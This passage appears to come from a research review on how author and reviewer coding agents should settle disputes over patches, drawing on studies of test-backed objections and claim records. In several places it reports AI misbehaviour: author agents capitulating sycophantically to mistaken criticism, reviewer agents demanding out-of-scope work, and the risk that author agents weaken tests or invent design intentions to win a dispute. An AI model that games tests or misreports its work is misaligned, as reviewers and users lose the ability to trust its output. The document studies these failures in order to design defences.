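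AI reviewers also comment on different things than human reviewers do. Lin and colleagues classed 75.9% of CodeRabbit's comments as about how the code functions, and they cite a Microsoft figure that only 15% of human reviews identify a possible defect. Much of the guidance for human reviewers is about taste, where giving way does little harm. With an AI reviewer, more disputes are about whether the code works, and a test can often settle those.

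### The argument for copying human norms

Agents already fill both roles on public projects. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), for example, sorted 8,757 CodeRabbit comments on pull requests written by Claude Code. The obvious way to govern such exchanges is to give the agents the rules that people use. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. The author knows the code better than the reviewer, so an author's disagreement is evidence that the comment may be wrong.
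2. The reviewer guards the shared codebase, so an author who wants to finish quickly can't simply wave a comment away.
3. Both have reputations to lose, so careless objections and false assurances are costly to the person who makes them.
4. Either can call in a senior colleague, so a dispute won't last forever.

If all four premises hold, two people can usually be trusted to talk through a disagreement without anyone checking every claim. The guides give no figures on how often this works, even for people. None of the premises holds automatically for agents.

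#### The author's knowledge

An author agent still in its original session has the task, the approaches it tried and its test results, while one in a fresh session, like Imbue's fixer, has only what it receives.

How much this matters depends on the objection. Lin and colleagues traced 43.4% of CodeRabbit's false alarms to a misreading of the code under review, and another 10.3% to code in other files that CodeRabbit hadn't seen. A fresh author agent could refute many of these by reading the files. But 43.0% came from a poor grasp of the system's overall design or behaviour. One developer rejected a security warning about storing a user's ID because a later step needed the ID, which a fresh agent might not know. Such an agent resembles an occasional contributor, who can correct a false claim but can't easily speak for the project's intentions. AI reviewers can have a similar gap. *Level Up!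 AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 32% of surveyed developers reported incorrect AI feedback caused by missing unwritten project knowledge.

A written record can replace some of the author's memory. It should be attached to the change and list the task, the decisions made, and the checks run with their results. When a reviewer misunderstands some code, Google's author guide advises the author to first clarify the code or add a comment to it, because later readers won't see an explanation left in the review tool. If the author is an agent, the next reader may be a new session of the same agent.

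A record also guards against invented intentions. A human maintainer can truthfully reply that a limitation is deliberate, but an author agent could write the same about a bug, and the false claim would be hard to catch. When an agent gives this reply, it should have to cite the task description, a design document or a person's instruction.

Chromium's *Respectful Code Reviews*, a guide from the open-source browser project, explains that a bad change usually means one person has information the other lacks. People can fix that by talking. When the author and reviewer are copies of the same model and have read the same files, neither has new information to share, so one of them has to find some, for instance by running a test.

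#### The reviewer as guardian

Human reviewers often have to maintain the code they approve. At Google, an owner of the relevant part of the codebase must approve each change. A reviewer agent doesn't have to maintain the code later, and it loses nothing by blocking good work or letting a bug through.

A reviewer agent's operator can still give it a standard to apply. Google's rule of approving any definite improvement seems especially useful, since Shen and colleagues found that reviewer agents often demand more than the issue requires. The operator also has to decide how serious it is to wrongly approve a change compared with wrongly rejecting one, because the agent has no stake of its own to judge by.

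#### Reputation

Colleagues stop listening to a human reviewer who blocks ten changes with false claims. This check doesn't work at all for reviewer agents that start each session afresh, because they begin the next review with a clean record even after ten false alarms.

Human guidance for authors is harder to apply to agents because it addresses a different weakness. Google's book chapter discusses pride in one's work and the fear that criticism reflects on job performance. Its author guide warns that "it's easy to reflexively think the comments are wrong". Author agents more often yield too easily, and warnings against defensiveness could make that worse. Telling them to resist doesn't work well either, since Bui's agents then refused valid objections too. It's safer to keep Google's question of whether the reviewer is correct and require evidence for the answer.

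A log of past objections and their outcomes can partly substitute for reputation. A team could use it to estimate how often a reviewer is right and decide how readily the author should defer. In *Level Up!*, 25% of developers reported feeding human responses back into the AI reviewer's instructions or context. Lin and colleagues trained small models on past replies to predict which comments developers would reject. The best one flagged 87% of the comments that developers rejected, and 68% of its flags were right.

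Used as a filter, it would lose many useful comments. If 56.3% of comments deserve rejection, as in the full data, those figures imply that it would block about half of the comments that developers accepted or discussed. It would also learn to suppress valid objections that developers rejected out of preference.

#### A senior colleague

This premise holds only if a person is available and knows something that the two agents don't. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review, and the people involved often steered the agent instead of reviewing its code independently. Calling another agent "senior" in its prompt doesn't give it any more knowledge.

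People's time is limited too. Google ran into this before coding agents existed, with tools that automatically generate many changes. The person running such a tool might have hundreds of changes in progress, so comments on even a small percentage could overwhelm them. Google therefore asks reviewers of these changes to raise only concerns specific to their own code and to take complaints about the tool itself to a separate oversight group. An agent team would need similar limits on what it refers to a person, and a rule for what happens when nobody responds.

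### Turning norms into instructions

Several human norms are fairly easy to turn into instructions. Chromium's *Respectful Changes*, the author's counterpart to its reviewer guide, is already close to a protocol. An author can adopt a suggestion, defer it with a bug number, or push back with additional information. The wordings below are illustrative.

| Human norm | Possible instruction |
|---|---|
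| Ask whether the reviewer is correct (Google) | Author: check each objection before editing, and cite the line or test result behind your answer. |
| Adopt, defer or push back (Chromium) | Author: answer every objection with a fix, a ticket number or a reason. |
| Justify a veto (Apache) | Reviewer: state what goes wrong and when. If you can't, mark the comment as optional. |
| Approve definite improvements (Google) | Reviewer: don't block a change over work that the task didn't ask for. |
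| Accept the author's choice between equally valid designs (Google) | Reviewer: propose an alternative only if you can name a fault in the current design. |
| Add information when explaining again (Google, Tidyverse) | Reviewer: after a reply, bring new evidence or withdraw the objection. |
| Record the outcome (Google, Tidyverse) | Both: write the decision and its reason where the next session will find them. |

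Under these rules, the author in the cache example would answer the complaint about a missing test by naming the test and showing that it fails on the old code. The reviewer would then have to find a fault in that test or withdraw the complaint. The author would have no such answer to the complaint about the deletion bug and would fix the bug.

Other norms are harder to write down. Instructing a reviewer to consider whether the author is right doesn't give it the ability to judge, and asking it to think again adds no new facts.

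The advice to keep explaining a point until the author understands it could do harm when the author is an agent. A person may need to hear an explanation twice, but a model may change a correct answer just because someone asks again, so a persistent reviewer could win without having a better argument. The instruction in the table therefore requires new evidence in each round.

Trust is also hard to write down. Google lets a reviewer approve a change with comments still open if the reviewer is confident, from knowing the author, that the author will deal with them properly. Between agents, something has to check the final edit, or a repair made after approval could break the code unnoticed. Promises to clean up later are even less reliable. Google and Tidyverse both warn that people who don't clean up right away usually never do, and an agent whose session has ended won't remember its promise.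 Deferring a cleanup therefore has to create a ticket that someone will pick up.

Agents can do without the advice on courtesy and mentoring, which mostly serves human relationships. They have no real equivalent of the video call, but they do have one for its written summary.

Apache's rule looks like the easiest to copy, but it may be much less effective for agents. A person has to spend time writing a technical justification and risks embarrassment if it's wrong, whereas a language model can produce a convincing one for almost any objection in seconds. The mistaken claims of faulty logic that Jin and Chen found so often would pass as technical justifications. For an agent, the rule has to require something that the author can check, such as an input that makes the code fail.

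## Requiring a failing test or other evidence with an objection

The kinds of evidence that a reviewer can give with an objection form a ladder, and the author has to take less on trust at each step up. For the deletion bug in the cache example, the reviewer could supply any of these:

| Evidence | Example | What the author can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | "Deletion is broken." | Nothing specific |
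| Cited line | "The delete function builds its key from the user number alone." | Whether the code matches the description |
| Concrete input with its output | "Store the record of A's user 7, delete it and look it up again. The record comes back." | Whether the same steps give the same output |
| Runnable test | The same steps as code, with the command that runs them | Whether the test fails |

If a reviewer cites only a line, the author knows where to look but still has to work out what goes wrong there. A concrete input is more useful because the reviewer can predict the output it will produce. The reviewer could have invented that output, though, so somebody has to repeat the steps, which a program can do if the reviewer supplies a runnable test.

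### Evidence that nobody has checked

Detailed but unchecked evidence can make a reviewer worse. Guo and colleagues collected 411 traces (records of a coding agent's patch, steps and logs) and labelled each by running the official tests. They then varied what a reviewer saw. Structured evidence was a set of organised but unverified notes on the changed code, the task's requirements and possible omissions. Grounded evidence came from a check the review system ran itself.

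On a small set of 32 traces, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of defects when it saw only the patch, and rejected almost no acceptable work. With structured evidence it caught 91% but also rejected 86% of the acceptable patches. Guo and colleagues used that set to settle their design, then ran six reviewers on another 122 traces, of which 90 were defective:

| Reviewer | Defects caught, structured evidence | Acceptable work rejected, structured evidence | Defects caught, official test results | Acceptable work rejected, official test results |
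|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With structured evidence, each reviewer rejected defective work at most 10 percentage points more often than acceptable work, so a rejection was almost no help to the author in judging whether the work was defective. The reviewers were old or small models, chosen to be weaker than the agent under review, and a current model would probably do better with the same evidence.

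The two perfect scores are less impressive because the official tests also supplied the labels, so the reviewers only had to read the answer from the test results. Qwen-2.5 72B still rejected nearly half of the acceptable patches. Guo and colleagues examined 198 of its mistaken rejections and found that 173 contradicted the test results the model had quoted in support. It seems safer for a program to act on test results directly than to have a model interpret them.

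### How a test-backed objection works

The program that runs the tests is called a harness, and neither agent should be able to change it. Guo and colleagues built one for reviewing patches. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, built another for a system in which one agent writes a test and a second agent repairs the code. Neither system has a reviewer agent object to a finished patch and wait for the author's answer, but their rules can be combined into a procedure that does:

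1. The reviewer submits a test, the exact command that runs it, and the part of the task that supports the expected result.
2. The harness makes a clean copy of the author's current version, adds the test and runs it.
3. If the test could not run properly, the harness discards the result and returns the error to the reviewer, which may try again a few times. Tao and colleagues allow five submissions.
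4. If the test passes, the objection lapses and the author changes nothing.
5. If the test fails, the author either fixes the code, after which the harness can run the test again, or disputes what the test expects. It may not edit the test.
6. If the two still disagree, an adjudicator decides.

Discarding set-up failures matters because reviewers treat them as evidence against a patch. In the smaller set of traces, Guo and colleagues' reviewer rejected four of five correct patches because of an unrelated execution error.

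A crash can also come from a real defect. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, an agent's repair to a database query made the code call itself endlessly, so the test stopped with a recursion error. A missing package or a timeout while installing software, however, isn't evidence for or against the author's work. The harness therefore has to determine what caused a failure, which it can't do from the exit code alone.

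In the cache example, the deletion bug suits this procedure well. The complaint about a missing test is harder to show with a failing test, because a missing test isn't a behavior of the program. The reviewer could instead try to support the complaint by restoring the old key and showing that every existing test still passes. Here the author's test would fail, which would refute the objection.

### The fail-on-base check

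A fail-on-base check runs a test on the code as it was before the author's patch (the base) and keeps the test only if it fails there. It asks whether the test detects the original problem. A test-backed objection concerns the author's current version. Running the test on both versions gives four possible results:

| Old code | Author's version | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The requested behaviour is still missing |
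| Fails | Passes | The patch fixes the tested case |
| Passes | Fails | The patch broke something that used to work |
| Passes | Passes | The test doesn't support the objection |

A strict fail-on-base rule discards every test that passes on the old code, including tests that expose bugs the patch introduced. It would reject the valid objection in the cache example. The old code used the key 7 both to store and to delete A's user 7, so a deletion test passes on that code. The test fails only after the patch changes the storage key.

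The check suited Guo and colleagues' purpose because most of the defects were omissions. Of the 101 defective GPT-5.4 traces in their main collection, 76 lacked some required behaviour, 16 contained no code change, and only 9 had broken something. A reviewer agent has to look for omissions and breakages, so it's better to run the test on the code before and after the patch and keep both results. If a test passed before the patch and fails after it, the old behaviour supports the reviewer's expectation, unless the task was to change that behaviour.

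### Generated tests in place of official ones

Reviewers don't normally have the official tests. Guo and colleagues designed their system of automatic checks for this situation. It rejects a submission that changes no code or introduces an error detectable without running the code. Otherwise, Gemini 2.5 Pro gets up to three attempts to write a test from the issue and the patch. If that test fails on the old code, its result on the patched code decides the case. Llama-3.1 8B judges the remaining cases.

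The system had a high rate of false rejections, 66% for GPT-5.4 patches and 67% for Gemini's, mostly because it rarely had a usable test. The automatic checks settled 36 of the 121 GPT-5.4 traces. The other 85 went to Llama, which made 19 of the 21 false rejections.

If only the automatic checks had been allowed to reject submissions, the system would have wrongly rejected 2 of the 32 acceptable patches instead of 21, but it would have caught at most 34 of the 89 defective submissions instead of about 68. A contest protocol that accepts only objections backed by tests makes the same kind of trade-off. Author agents have fewer chances to give in to mistaken objections, but more real defects remain.

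The generated tests were also fairly weak evidence of whether a patch was defective. When a test still failed on the patched code, the patch was defective 82% of the time, not far above the rate of roughly 70% for all code-changing submissions. When a test passed, the patch was acceptable only 30% of the time, no better than the overall rate. The 82% and 30% figures are based on only about 20 tests.

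Some of the tests were too strict and others too lenient. One Django test failed on both the official fix and the agent's patch because it checked for behaviour that the issue didn't require. Another test checked only part of the required behaviour, so it passed a patch that fails the official tests. An author given the overly strict test would need a way to dispute it.

### A reproduction shows behaviour, not a defect

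Current reviewers often supply evidence even when no rule requires it. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework, at three effort settings each, for a total of 810 reviews. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests. They accepted the patch in 290 of the 495 reviews of wrong patches and rejected it in 27 of the 315 reviews of correct ones. Of the 232 rejections, 216 included a reproduction, meaning an input with its output or a command with its result.

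Only 16 rejections lacked a reproduction, so at least 11 of the 27 false alarms must have had one. A rule that blocked those 16 rejections would have made little difference. Of all the rejections, 88% were of wrong patches. The rule would have raised that share to 95% if all 16 were false alarms, and lowered it slightly if all 16 were correct.

The false alarms survived because most of them described the code accurately. Besides the 18 that described a flaw also present in the official fix, five described a real defect outside the scope of the issue, and only one described a defect that doesn't occur. No person checked this sorting, but the pattern is clear enough to affect how a protocol should use reproductions.

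A reviewer who objects is claiming both that a certain input produces a certain output and that the task requires a different output. A reproduction proves only the first claim. In the cache example, a reviewer might store a record under an empty tenant name and show that the cache accepts it. Accepting it is a defect only if the cache is supposed to reject empty names. Running the code again can't settle that, so the reviewer has to point to the task, the documentation or an existing test.

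The same question may explain many of the missed defects. In 111 of the 290 mistaken acceptances, the reviewer described the defect that the hidden test checks for but still accepted the patch. Those reviewers may have decided that the issue didn't require anything different, and sometimes they may have been right.

Asking for a reproduction should help more with reviewers that can't run code, such as the older models that Jin and Chen studied. It would have exposed many of those models' mistaken claims of faulty logic.

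### Rules for what a test may expect

A test contains the claim about what the task requires, in the form of its expected result. A reviewer can easily write a test that fails for a bad reason, for example by expecting a particular error message that nobody asked for. Tao and colleagues give their test-writing agent several rules to prevent this:

- Test a public function, command or visible output. Don't test an internal detail just because it's easy to inspect.
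- Expect an exact value, message or order only if the issue, the documentation or an existing public test specifies it. Otherwise, check the weakest visible property that the issue guarantees and the buggy code violates.
- Write down the evidence for the expected result, the other readings of the issue that were considered, and the tempting details deliberately left unchecked.
- Name the exact tests to run. The harness rejects a command that runs a whole file or suite.

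The rule about exact values would have excluded the official test that checks that the date widget returns "0-0-0". A reviewer following the rule could test only that the widget no longer crashes.

The test writer in this system sees the issue and the buggy code but never the author's patch, so it can't copy the patch's mistakes into the test. Both agents can still misread the issue in the same way. The harness then freezes the test, and the author gets up to five rounds to pass it. The author is told that the test may be wrong or too specific, and can submit its patch even if the test still fails.

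Tao and colleagues measured how much test quality matters. In every row below, the author is Qwen3.5-35B, working on SWE-bench Verified. A test is valid if it fails on the buggy code and passes on the official fix.

| Who wrote the tests | Issues for which the writer produced a valid test | Tasks the author solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
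| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The official test writers | – | 69.4% |

The author solved about 20 fewer of the benchmark's 500 tasks with the untrained model's tests than with no tests. Every test that reached the author had first failed on the buggy code, so the fail-on-base check didn't keep the harmful ones out.

Training the author didn't protect it from poor tests either. A version trained to repair code from test feedback solved 68.3% of the tasks without tests and 64.6% with poor ones, although it was free to ignore them. Tao and colleagues don't report how often authors did so. An author in this system sees only the output of the failed run, not the test itself, so it has little evidence to check a suspicion that the test is wrong. A contest protocol should let the author read the test but not edit it.

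### Replacing a disputed test

An author that disputes a test could propose a corrected version instead of just explaining what is wrong with it. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, a benchmark for coding agents in long conversations, developed a way to check such proposals. Some of the benchmark's official tests fail correct patches because they depend on names or structures in the official fix. A judging agent can then request a rewritten test, which has to get through three gates:

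1. The rewritten test passes on the author's version, and so do the tests that guard existing behaviour.
2. The rewritten test fails on the old code.
3. A second agent, from a different model family, agrees that the new test still checks what the issue requires.

In one case, the official test called a battery estimator by the function name in the official fix, but the author had used a different name. The rewritten test found the function by the form of its inputs, kept all 22 expected pairs of voltage and charge level, and passed all three gates.

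The system granted 51.2% of the requests and refused 62. In 47 of the refusals, the rewritten test or another test failed on the author's version. Six rewritten tests passed on both the author's version and the old code, so they no longer tested the fix. The remaining nine passed both execution gates but dropped behaviour that the issue required. One replaced an optional list of file paths with a single path.

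These figures imply that 74 requests reached the third gate, so about one in eight of the rewrites that looked fine when run had weakened the test. An author agent might weaken tests more often, because a weaker test would end the dispute in its favour. Wu and colleagues' results don't measure how author agents would behave, because the benchmark's judge files the requests. In a dispute over newly broken behaviour, the protocol would also have to drop the second gate, since even a good test passes on the old code.

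### Objections that are hard to test

If a reviewer must supply a working test, the author can ignore any valid objection that the reviewer can't write a test for. This rule could exclude a large share of valid objections. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, the trained Qwen model failed to produce a valid test for 38% of the known bugs, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed for 12%. The Qwen model, trained only on Python, produced valid tests for 67% of Rust issues but only 26% of C issues and 2% of Java issues. These figures probably overstate the loss for objections about wrong output, because a reviewer that has already found a failing input has an easier job than a model starting from an issue report.

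Omissions are usually easy to test once someone has noticed them. One GPT-5.4 patch in Guo and colleagues' collection was supposed to make a Django query option accept only True or False. It checked whether the value was in (True, False), but Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the option still accepted 1. A reviewer that thinks of trying 1 can write the test in a few lines.

Guo and colleagues found that models caught omissions far more often when told what was missing. They removed one branch of the logic from each of 15 correct patches. GPT-4.1 caught 53% of the omissions from structured evidence and all of them once the notes named the missing piece. Llama-3.1 8B went from 7% to 100%. A protocol could therefore let a reviewer report a suspected omission without a test, as long as the reviewer names the missing behaviour and the requirement it comes from. The author, or a separate test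 writer, could then write the test.

Passing one such test doesn't show that nothing else is missing. Tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol raised its own score on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%, but on SWE-bench Pro only from 61.6% to 62.3%. Official test results raised the Pro score to 73.4%. The generated tests probably helped less on Pro because each one targets a single behaviour, and Pro tasks have about 14 official tests for the new behaviour on average, compared with three in Verified.

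**Security** objections vary in how easily a test can demonstrate them. The leak between tenants in the cache example has a simple test, but a flaw that depends on the exact timing of two requests may show up in one run out of thousands, so the test would usually pass. For objections like this, it seems reasonable to accept evidence from a lower step on the ladder. The reviewer would name the input an attacker controls, the path it takes through the code and the resulting harm. If the author disagrees, a person should decide, because missing a real security hole can do far more harm than an unnecessary edit.

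There is little evidence on how reviewer agents would handle such a rule. Shen and colleagues told their reviewers not to reject a patch over security, performance, style or complexity, so the reviewers' error rates don't apply to those objections.

A reviewer usually can't write a failing test for a design objection. A patch that copies an existing validation routine may pass every test but cause trouble when someone later updates only one copy. The reviewer can at least cite both copies and any project rule against duplication. If it can't cite a rule or a concrete consequence, acting on the comment should be optional, though the author should still have to answer it.

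### The cost of writing tests

Reproductions are cheap. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, a review that included running commands and producing the reproductions cost 9.5 cents on average with Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort, and less than a cent with Haiku 5.5 at high effort.

A permanent test that fits the project's own test suite takes more work. In two examples that Tao and colleagues detail, the agent needed 40 model calls to write each test. Revising the code took only 13 extra turns on average across the 120 attempts that did so, though one in ten took at least 34. Every objection, including a mistaken one, also requires a test, while the code needs repair only when a test fails.

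Giving a reviewer tools to run code doesn't ensure it will use them. In a small comparison by Guo and colleagues, a GPT-4.1 reviewer with such tools read 84,000 to 91,000 tokens per submission but issued fewer than one command on average.

Given these drawbacks, a sensible default is to require every objection about behaviour to include a reproduction and the source of the expected result, and to have the harness rerun the reproduction. The reviewer would write a full test only if the author disputes the objection or the project wants to keep the test. This saves the most work when reviewers are usually right, because the author can fix an obvious bug from the reproduction alone.

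## Recording what was checked before reading the objection

When an objection comes without a runnable test, the author agent has to weigh it against what it already knows about its own work. In October 2026 Bui, a researcher at Google, proposed a method called Thinking-in-Bets to help author agents do this better. Before reading any feedback, the agent writes down its main claims about the work, its confidence in each, and what it has checked. It then uses this record to decide what to change. The method needs extra prompts but no training. Most of Bui's tests used complaints from simulated users, not objections from a reviewer agent.

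### The record and the revision rule

Bui calls the record a Claim Checklist. It has three to ten claims, each a decision or assumption that the work depends on, such as "the parser accepts ISO dates only". For each claim, the author agent gives a probability from 0 to 1 that it is correct and lists the evidence, which might be a test result, a file, a quotation from the request, or "none (guess)". A second list gives the approaches the agent has ruled out and why, so that it doesn't return to them. The user never sees the record.

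When feedback arrives, the program running the session adds the record and a revision rule to the message. The author works out which claims the feedback concerns and leaves the others alone. Its next step depends on its confidence in the claim and on how specific the complaint is:

| Confidence in the claim | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Check the reported fault and revise only if the check confirms it |
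| Below 0.5 | Ask one question before editing if several weak claims could be the target | Fix that part and keep the rest |

After any check, the author updates its confidence. It keeps the work if the new confidence is at least 0.5 and fixes it otherwise. Bui picked the threshold by hand, and the probabilities are the model's own estimates.

The session in which a default agent broke three of 153 passing tests also shows how the record works. A user had asked for a login class that preserves cookies. Before the user's fifth message, the agent with a record noted 0.95 confidence that the class updates cookies before sending the final request, and cited a passing test. The user then said the cookie handling "doesn't seem right" and told the agent to "Redo it." The agent kept its code, so all 153 tests still passed, and it explained how the code worked and asked which case needed changing.

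Bui uses Bayes' rule to explain why the author should assess its work and the complaint separately. In its odds form, the rule is

odds that the claim is true after the complaint = odds before the complaint × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of receiving this complaint if the claim is true, divided by the chance of receiving it if the claim is false. The odds that the claim is true before the complaint depend only on the author's earlier checks. Writing those odds down before reading the complaint prevents the author from counting it twice, once by lowering the starting odds and again through the likelihood ratio.

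A claim with 0.95 confidence has odds of 19 to 1, so lowering it to 0.5 takes an objection that is 19 times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. A good reviewer's objections may reach only about half that ratio. In the study by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort was about nine times as likely to reject a wrong patch as a correct one. If the same ratio held for a single claim, an objection would lower 0.95 confidence to 0.67, and 0.9 confidence to just under 0.5. An author with a reviewer this good should therefore recheck a claim even after a vague objection, whereas Bui's rule only has the author ask for a failing case.

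### The cache fix with a record

Before reading the review of its cache fix, the author agent might write:

| Claim | Confidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two tenants with the same user number have separate entries, and a test covers this | 0.95 | The new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code |
| Deleting a record removes it from the cache | 0.7 | None (guess) |

The first objection is that no test covers two tenants who share a user number. It is specific and concerns a strong claim, so the author opens the test, confirms that it creates user 7 under both tenants, and replies with the test's name. If the reviewer had written only that the tests were inadequate, the author would have asked which case was missing.

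The second objection is that deletion still uses the user number alone. The author's confidence is above 0.5, so the author checks this objection too. It stores a record, deletes it and looks it up again. The record comes back, so the author's confidence falls below 0.5 and it fixes the deletion code.

That example is a favourable one, because an author that forgot to change the deletion code may not have thought about deletion at all, and its record would then have no claim about it. Under Bui's prompt, the author must change the work only for claims that have fallen below the threshold and keep everything else exactly as it is. Taken literally, this would stop the author from fixing a defect that none of its claims covers. A reviewer loop therefore needs an extra rule that if an objection matches no claim, the author adds one, marks it as unchecked and tests it.

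### Why the record comes first

The idea comes from research on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes a standard way to measure it. People estimate how likely an event is, learn the outcome, and then try to recall their estimate. Researchers compare the recalled estimate with the written original. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) reported that knowing an outcome also changed how relevant people thought the earlier facts were, and that people were largely unaware of this. Annie Duke's book *Thinking in Bets*, which gave the method its name, recommends writing down beliefs, reasons and confidence before the outcome is known. For an author agent, the reviewer's objection takes the place of the outcome, so the agent records what it has checked before reading the objection.

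The analogy is loose because a person's memory of an earlier judgment can change, while an agent's test results normally stay in its session word for word. The agent may still give them less weight after it reads an objection.

Bui tested the effect of timing in the 100 trials with finished reports and calculations. Writing the record before reading the criticism cut capitulation from 54.7% to 12.0%. When the models used the same record format and revision rule but wrote the record after reading the criticism, they still broke 45.3% of the correct drafts. They repaired flawed drafts about equally often with either timing. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from writing the record first.

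Telling a model to disregard an objection it has read is a poor substitute for recording what it checked beforehand. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, had two models take sides in everyday disputes, with one side labelled as the user's. An instruction not to be sycophantic left Qwen2.5-7B strongly biased towards the user and made GPT-4.1 biased against the user. They then gave each model the verdict of a fresh copy of itself that didn't know which side was the user's. Qwen adopted that verdict in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%, and the bias shrank considerably. After an objection arrives, a contest protocol could similarly ask for an assessment from a copy of the author agent that hasn't seen the objection.

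Models also tend to stick with an answer they can see. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, then gave it advice attributed to another model. When the advice contradicted its answer, Gemma changed its mind 85.0% of the time if its earlier answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. Gemma's final confidence in its first choice was on average 0.30 lower than Bayes' rule implied when the answer was hidden and 0.09 higher when it was visible.

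Most of the overreaction to criticism disappeared when the earlier answer was visible. But even when the advice was blank, seeing that answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.21 more than was justified. A visible record could therefore also make it harder for an author to give up a wrong answer.

### Results on patches

In Bui's largest experiment, patch review, five Gemini models judged whether existing patches met each requirement of a task, then judged again after a complaint that named no failing case. The models didn't edit any code, so capitulating here meant changing a verdict. The record cut reversals of correct verdicts from 12.2% (744 of 6,074) to 0.02% (1 of 6,130). The complaints gave no hint of which requirement might be at fault, whereas reviewer agents usually give the author more to consider.

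A second experiment, which Bui calls SWE-Pushback-Hidden, is closer to a real loop between an author and a reviewer. The author finished and tested a patch, then received a review complaint about one requirement. A hidden test established whether the complaint was valid. The experiment used up to 110 tasks per model.

| Model | Capitulation, default | Capitulation, with record | Pass rate before and after review, default | Pass rate before and after review, with record |
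|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21.2% | 9.1% | 3.6% → 3.6% | 6.4% → 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.0% | 9.4% | 25.5% → 28.2% | 28.4% → 33.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.1% | 4.3% | 27.8% → 40.7% | 25.4% → 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% → 13.5% | 1.9% → 26.4% |

Capitulation fell for all four models. The final pass rate rose for three but fell for 3.6 Flash, from 40.7% to 32.2%. 3.6 Flash gained 12.9 percentage points during review by default but only 6.8 with the record, so different starting points don't explain the fall. A shorter record, with claims and probabilities but no evidence, gave 3.6 Flash a final pass rate of 38.6%, slightly below the default. Some of these rates are based on few cases. For example, the capitulation rates for 3.8 Flash come from at most 28 complaints each.

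The record also made authors less likely to make an edit after a valid bug report. Across the four models, they made no edit after 25 of 98 valid reports by default and after 42 of 95 with the full record. The pass rates suggest that many of the default agents' edits failed to fix the bug, but making no edit always leaves it in place.

Some of the benefit may come from reviewing the work before replying rather than from writing the record. In another version, the author reviewed its work before replying but wrote no checklist. With 3.8 Flash, the author in this version never capitulated and finished with a 25.0% pass rate, against 26.4% for the full record. With 3.5 Flash, it capitulated to 7.1% of mistaken complaints and finished at 37.6%, better than the full record on both counts. This version was clearly worse than the full record only with Flash-Lite, the weakest model, where the author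 capitulated to 18.8% of mistaken complaints and finished at 2.8%.

### How much the rule does alone

Bui argues that the record and the revision rule are both necessary. The record saves an author from having to judge its work afresh after reading the complaint, but without the rule it still treats any objection as an order to change something. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) supports the need for the rule. It found that models' actions often didn't match their stated confidence, so an agent that writes down 0.95 may not act as if it were 95% sure.

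A comparison of the method's parts shows that the rule can do a lot by itself, though. In the rule-only version, the author has no checklist, just an instruction to stand firm unless the reply contains new evidence. The table gives capitulation rates averaged over the four Flash models:

| Version | Patches (SWE-Together) | Patches (SWE-Interact) | Reports | Exam answers | Open-ended answers (SycEval) |
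|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 15.9% | 11.4% | 58.3% | 46.8% | 12.6% |
| Control prompt of similar length | 13.2% | 8.4% | 46.7% | 37.0% | 12.5% |
| Rule only | 4.4% | 1.9% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 6.2% |
| Claims, evidence and rule | 1.2% | 1.1% | 8.3% | 8.7% | 5.9% |
| Claims, probabilities and rule | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Full record and rule | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 6.5% |

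The rule alone removed most capitulations on patches and reports, and the full record was no better than the rule alone on the open-ended questions. This is evidence against Bui's claim that the rule fails without the checklist. The record did reduce capitulation further on the other four sets, and the author could see from it which parts of its work it had already judged sound.

The evidence notes added almost nothing. On the exam questions, where the models had no checking tools, the notes were often filler such as "checked manually", and the record worked better without them. But in a loop with a reviewer agent, the author can quote a test name from the notes to help the reviewer find out whether its objection was wrong, which a probability wouldn't do.

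A low capitulation rate again reflects only part of the effect. On the open-ended questions, average balanced accuracy was 77.2% by default, 72.1% with the rule alone and 73.8% with the full record. With the full record, the models abandoned fewer correct answers than by default, but they also corrected fewer wrong ones, and that loss outweighed the gain.

### Prompts to stand firm

Bui also tried four prompts that told the author, with increasing insistence, not to give in to criticism. The test used 476 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Half of the hints disputed a correct answer and half pointed out a real mistake. As the prompts grew stronger, the models resisted more of the mistaken hints and accepted fewer of the valid ones.

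A general instruction to stand firm makes an author agent harder to persuade of any change, whether it verified the work or guessed. With a record of what it checked, the author can be more selective, defending a claim it marked at 0.95 confidence and accepting a hint about one it marked at 0.4.

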